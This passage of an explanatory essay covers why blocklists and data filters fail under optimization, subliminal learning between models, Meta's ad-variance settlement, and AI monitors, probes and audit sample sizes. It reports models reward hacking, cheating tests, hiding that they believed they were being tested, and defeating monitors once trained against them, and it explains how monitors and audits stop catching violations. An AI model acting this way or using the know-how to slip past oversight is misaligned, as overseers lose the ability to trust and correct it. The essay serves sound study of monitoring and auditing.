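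A model can still learn some things from fragments of text that survive filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short passages in otherwise English documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared discarding whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. They used classifiers rather than word lists for both.

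An unfiltered model could match the largest document-filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computing power, and the largest token-filtered model with less than 1/7,000. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though bigger models might be expected to make better use of whatever a filter misses.

Optimization can begin after the developer releases a model. People who download it can train it further or put the information that was filtered out in a prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues think that anyone trying to retrain such a model would find it harder to get good training text than to pay for computing power. The filter only hinders these people if retraining the model or finding the missing information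 is hard.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Filtering can also fail completely even when nothing is trying to evade it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even if the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had not been given the instruction.

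The students often came to prefer their teacher's favourite animal, and the effect could be much larger for politicians. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the students' preference for some animals fell, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

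This data consists of numbers, so a list of forbidden words would match nothing in it, and a list of forbidden numbers would hardly help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

The signal can lie in how often harmless items appear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. Small Pythia models trained on these draws still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%, so order and context must matter too.

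### How can numbers carry a preference?

The teacher doesn't plan a code, and nothing in the training rewards it for getting a message past the filter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction that makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the fondness for cats.

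To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers but left the instruction in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When the researchers added the shift to a teacher without the instruction, its students did acquire the preference.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained a small Llama model to predict uniformly random numbers, after estimating how much each number would push it toward naming the elephant as its favourite animal. When they ignored the 27% of numbers estimated to push hardest against elephants during training, the model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Ignoring randomly chosen numbers instead made almost no difference.

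The researchers had to search for the useful numbers, but the links between numbers and elephants were already in the model. The useful numbers differed from one model to another. Such redundant encodings are a by-product of how a network stores information, much as postal codes correlated with race before any lender built a model.

A blocklist keeps its initial coverage if nothing optimizes against it. That coverage was high in *Deep Ignorance* but is close to zero for subliminal learning.

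### Do the models need a common origin?

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that the teacher's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) differ from the student's by a small amount δ. On unrelated prompts, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J converts small changes in weights into changes in output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

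δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any data therefore never moves the student away from it, to a first approximation, and usually moves it closer. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trait carries over. The argument also needs δ to be small, which it won't be if the two models started from different random weights.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a common origin is necessary. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted how many had a stronger preference than any control student.

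| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results were far beyond what chance would produce, so a common origin isn't necessary. The effect is usually small without one, though the largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

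The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 9%.

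Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes the part about LoRA. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, the effect appeared with add-ons of every size. It also appeared when the whole model was trained, though this took up to a million examples instead of 10,000. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training a whole model. The dependence on context still stands, and most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they provide little evidence about how easily a dangerous trait would spread.

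Filtering also fails in more realistic training, perhaps for other reasons. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on answers written by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash picked up Pro's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 7% of examples that mentioned a date had almost no effect on the habit. Replacing only the answers in those examples with answers from other models removed it.

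Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different starting weights. The later results from Tang and colleagues weaken that argument but don't overturn it. Mild versions of the habit elsewhere in the data could also explain the failure. Either way, a developer who discards flagged examples may do better to replace them with answers from a model that lacks the trait.

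### Questions to ask about a list

Suppose a washing machine company is building a customer-service chatbot. It doesn't want the chatbot to give advice about a discontinued machine, so it drops every page of its old manuals that contains the machine's model number. It also wants the chatbot to stop promising refunds, so during reinforcement learning it subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply contains one of 50 phrases about refunds. The rest of the reward comes from customers' ratings.

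| Question | Dropping manual pages | Penalizing refund phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything adapt to what the list lets through? | No, the pages already exist | Yes, training reinforces replies that score well |
| Can the same harm occur without a listed item? | Sometimes, if a page describes the machine without its number | Easily, since a promise of money can take many forms |
| Does an unlisted form gain more than it costs? | No, a page gains nothing by staying in | Yes, if customers give higher ratings to promises |
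| How strong is the pressure relative to the coverage? | Nothing pushes pages past the list | Strong, if training is long and β is small |

For the manuals, the company can check a random sample of the remaining pages. If it reads 300 and none describes the old machine, probably fewer than 1% do, and that estimate will still be right next month. The answer would change if the company added example conversations written by an older chatbot that still recommended the machine. It would then need to ask who wrote the text as well as what it contains.

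For the refund phrases, a similar check of old conversations would be little help in predicting what the chatbot will write after training. The list might still be enough if the company trained the chatbot only briefly, or if customers didn't rate replies higher for promising them money.

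## What can watch an optimizing system better than a list?

A check on results, or a monitor that judges what a text or action means, can catch behaviour that nobody thought to list. Both can still fail under optimization, so a developer also needs an audit that plays no part in training. For AI agents, the developer can also limit what a call can reach.

### Measuring who sees an ad

Facebook's Special Ad Audiences tool ignored users' gender but still selected mostly women when its source audience was women. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing, but the company settled within days. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to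 build a system to reduce disparities in who saw them.

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares two sets of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. The actual audience is everyone who sees this particular ad. For each group, Meta works out its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those thirty days, and its share of this ad's impressions. (An impression is one showing of an ad to one person.) The settlement then defines

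variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Variance here is roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group's share of impressions to match its eligible share. It differs from the usual statistical variance. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men get 40% of the ad's impressions and women get 60%, the variance is 10%.

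To reduce the variance, the system changes bids. Whenever an ad could appear to someone, Meta runs an auction in which each competing ad has a total value of

bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

where the estimated action rate is how likely the person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta normally sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget. The Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the bid for a particular viewer to bring the shares closer together. The part that makes this choice doesn't receive the viewer's gender or race. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, so anything it knows about the viewer's group has to come from proxies in that summary.

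The measurement requires group data. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. A strict policy of fairness through unawareness would have ruled this out.

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions. By the end of that year, variance had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of those ads and for estimated race in 81.0%.

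### Less variance, but fewer people reached

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical ads. Meta applies the system to any ad that an advertiser declares to be about housing, so the researchers declared only one ad in each pair. The ads were really for things like golf, a hair product and universities, because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads. They ran 36 pairs, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours and targeting lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender.

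The system reduced variance. For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the system switched on. This estimate assumes the system hits its target on average. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the system makes audiences similar across ads than that it gives them the right make-up.

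Alongside this improvement, ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The hair-product ad, which the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women without the system, reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. This is called levelling down, when a disparity shrinks because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing.

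The settlement's definition of variance allows this because it uses only shares. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, and the eligible shares are equal. Cutting the women's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 10% to zero without showing the ad to any more men.

Counting impressions creates another gap. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman also gives zero variance. They recommend counting the people reached instead.

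The targets also count a tiny ad the same as a huge one. The researchers found that the largest 19% of about 33,000 political ads from 2024 accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, a platform could meet the 81% target for race while leaving almost four-fifths of impressions uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, but the terms would permit it.

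The settlement's measure left out reach and cost, and both got worse, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on incomplete objectives would lead us to expect. Even so, the system reduced the disparity it targeted in every test on race, whereas withholding profile fields had left most of the gender skew in place.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single ad under Meta's system. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. So the extra cost resulted from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

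They don't present budget-splitting as a finished solution. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and somebody has to know which group each person belongs to. Housing advertisers can't split their budgets this way themselves on Meta, because the settlement bars targeting options related to protected characteristics. Meta could do it for them with the estimates of race it already makes.

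### Without a court-ordered target

Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared their hair-product ad to be about housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it to be about jobs or credit, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. Variance stayed above the 10% threshold. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but the difference was consistent.

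Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* dates from January 2025 and lists compliance reports only up to December 2024, so it doesn't show whether Meta has kept the system fully effective. The job and credit ads are the best guide, and a discouraging one, to what Meta might do when nobody requires it to meet a numerical target.

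### Monitors that judge meaning

Many kinds of misbehaviour are harder to count than ad impressions. Unlike a word list, a language model used as a monitor can recognize a plan to cheat in wording it has never seen. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn write that AI developers now oversee the agents they use internally mainly with AI monitors. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

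Anthropic also uses this kind of monitor to look for misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output.

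With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss.

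A false-positive rate of 1% also creates a lot of review work when few conversations deserve a flag. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000. Out of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Presumably the priority score matters because it lets people start with the worst cases.

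Self-assessment seems well suited to spotting harmful requests from users. Using it to catch the model's own misconduct would be riskier, because the monitor would depend on the model being honest about what it had just done.

In a related test, OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions about its work and had a separate monitor read the replies. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time. It helped more when the monitor could also read the reasoning behind the replies, which suggests that models' reasoning reveals more than their replies to the user. OpenAI also found that larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer generally did better. In one test, on reasoning about flattery, monitorability was very low.

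All of this depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended investing in CoT monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The warning looks better founded now. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can also do more without written reasoning than its predecessor (see the section on forbidden strings).

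### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity doesn't need the model to write anything down. The simplest such monitor is a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the experiments by Jiang and colleagues also found that monitors of internal activity can work well.

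A probe only looks for what its builders fitted it to find. Anthropic has been developing a more open-ended method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models:

1. One model receives numbers that represent the target model's internal state and writes a description of them.
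2. The other model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.

Reinforcement learning trains both models to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which requires the description to carry information about the internal state.

The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In principle, training could turn it into a private code, much as a penalty on listed words led small models to adopt new notation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which seems wise given this reward.

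By December 2026, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were supporting monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But according to Lindsey, whose team builds the tools, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

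The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Training can also defeat monitors that judge meaning, as the experiments with judges and probes showed. So a developer who relies on one needs another way to check whether it works.

### Why an audit needs a different signal

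Training against a monitor favours outputs that the monitor scores well. Some of those outputs are good, and the monitor scores the others too highly. Rerunning the same monitor after training can't distinguish the two, because it will make the same mistakes.

Suppose training has eliminated every kind of cheat that a model's monitor can detect, but 100 of the trained model's 10,000 outputs are still cheats. The monitor finds none of them. A different check that misses one cheat in five at random would find about 80, even if the monitor was the more accurate of the two before training.

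But the audit has to make different mistakes from the monitor, and a second monitor of the same kind may make the same ones, as Wong and colleagues found when they switched judges. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests worked better because they ran the programs, while the monitors checked the model's reasoning or internal activity.

The Meta settlement failed to keep the two signals apart. Meta's system is designed to reduce variance, and Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews it, calculates the same variance from summary figures that Meta supplies. Meta also pays Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Guidehouse can catch an arithmetic error or a missed target, but it runs no test ads and receives no cost data, so it couldn't have found the rise in cost per person. Imana and colleagues found it by buying their own ads and measuring something the system wasn't designed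 to improve.

### How many outputs to check

An audit can be quite small if its only job is to show that a problem isn't common. Suppose a share *p* of a system's outputs are violations, and an auditor checks *n* outputs chosen at random. If the auditor never misses a violation, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.01. That requires

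*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

so the auditor needs 299 outputs with no violation among them. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty.

Real auditors miss things. If an auditor catches a share *s* of the violations, each output has a probability of *sp* of producing a detected violation, and the requirement becomes

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *sp*)

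With *s* = 0.8, the number of outputs rises from 299 to 373. The table gives the number for other cases, assuming the auditor finds nothing.

| Rate to rule out | Auditor catches all violations | Auditor catches 80% | Auditor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

A sample about a quarter larger makes up for missing a fifth of violations. Ruling out rarer violations takes a much larger sample. A system that produces a million outputs a day could have almost 10,000 violations a day and still have a violation rate below 1%.

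An auditor who finds one violation in 299 outputs can no longer rule out a violation rate of 1%, only rates of about 1.6% or more. To rule out 1% while allowing for one detected violation, the auditor would have needed to plan from the start to check 473 outputs, again assuming that no violations go undetected.

The outputs also have to be a random sample of what the system does in real use. A clean result on test prompts is weak evidence about other prompts, especially if the model can recognize a test. The calculation covers only the version that the auditor checked.

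The value of *s* is harder to establish than the value of *n*. One way to estimate it is to plant known violations among the outputs and count how many the auditor catches. If the auditor catches 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, the audit would need 453 outputs instead of 373. Somebody also had to think of each planted violation, so an auditor may do worse on violations that emerged from training. If the auditor cannot detect some form of violation, a clean result puts no limit on how common that form is, whatever the sample size.

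### How an audit becomes a target

An audit can stay out of the reward and still end up shaping the system. A developer who fails an audit will usually change something and try again. Suppose the true rate of violations is exactly 1% and none of the changes makes any difference. Each new audit of 299 outputs has about a 5% chance of coming back clean. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one was clean is

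1 − 0.95^10

or about 40%, and after fourteen it is just over half. The developer releases the version that passed, with what looks like 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

Larger samples can fix this part of the problem. A developer who expects up to ten attempts could require each one to meet a 99.5% standard instead of 95%, which takes 528 outputs per attempt if the auditor misses nothing. The chance that any of the ten passes by luck then stays below 5%.

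They can't fix the case where the changes work, but only on violations the audit can recognize. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are violations and the auditor recognizes 80% of them. The developer retrains the model on each round's findings until the auditor finds nothing. This removes the recognizable violations, 1.6% of outputs, and leaves the other 0.4%. The model is better than before, but the auditor now catches none of the remaining violations, so a calculation that still assumes it catches 80% is wrong. If those violations also earn a high reward, further training will make them more common while every audit comes back clean.

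This is the same process that makes a blocklist less effective over time, except that engineers relay the feedback manually. It is slower than a penalty in the reward, since an engineer might run ten rounds, whereas a training run makes thousands of updates. Each round can also do less damage if the engineers repair the cause of a violation, such as a faulty test that rewards cheating, instead of training the model on the flagged outputs. Repairing the test removes the gain from every form of cheating that relied on the fault, including forms the auditor never noticed.

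A developer can also use two audits. Engineers run the first as often as they like to find and fix problems. They run the second only when they think the system is ready, and they learn only whether it passed. Once they change the system in response to a failure, the second audit starts to become a target too, and someone needs to build a new one, preferably with a different method.

It helps if that person doesn't work for the developer. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose *embedded evaluations*, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test its safety claims. These include claims that its monitors cover all of the company's internal use of agents and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The arrangement would give evaluators the kind of access that Meta's reviewer lacked, but if their findings were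 used to develop every new version, they would face the same problem as internal evaluators.

### Using a list as an alarm

A blocklist is still useful because it can search every output with little compute and find rare violations that a small audit would almost certainly miss. If one output in 100,000 contains a serious violation, an audit of 299 outputs has about a 0.3% chance of including one. A list that catches only half of them would find about five violations in a million outputs.

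If the list also matches one harmless output in 1,000, it will flag about 1,000 harmless outputs along with those five violations. A language model can review the flagged outputs first, so that people read only the most likely violations. This takes much less compute than having the model read all million outputs, but it misses any violation the list doesn't match.

How long the list stays useful depends largely on what the developer does with a match. Suppose a coding agent's reasoning contains a listed phrase about fooling a test. The developer should find out what the agent did, look for the same behaviour in outputs that don't contain the phrase, and fix whatever rewarded the behaviour. If the developer instead penalizes the phrase, or discards the outputs that contain it and retrains, the matches may stop while the behaviour continues.

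Alarms can also become rarer for good reasons, such as a successful repair. To find out why they fell, the developer can audit random samples of outputs from before and after the change, using a method that doesn't depend on the listed words. If alarms have fallen by 90% but violations are about as common in both samples, the list has probably stopped detecting them.
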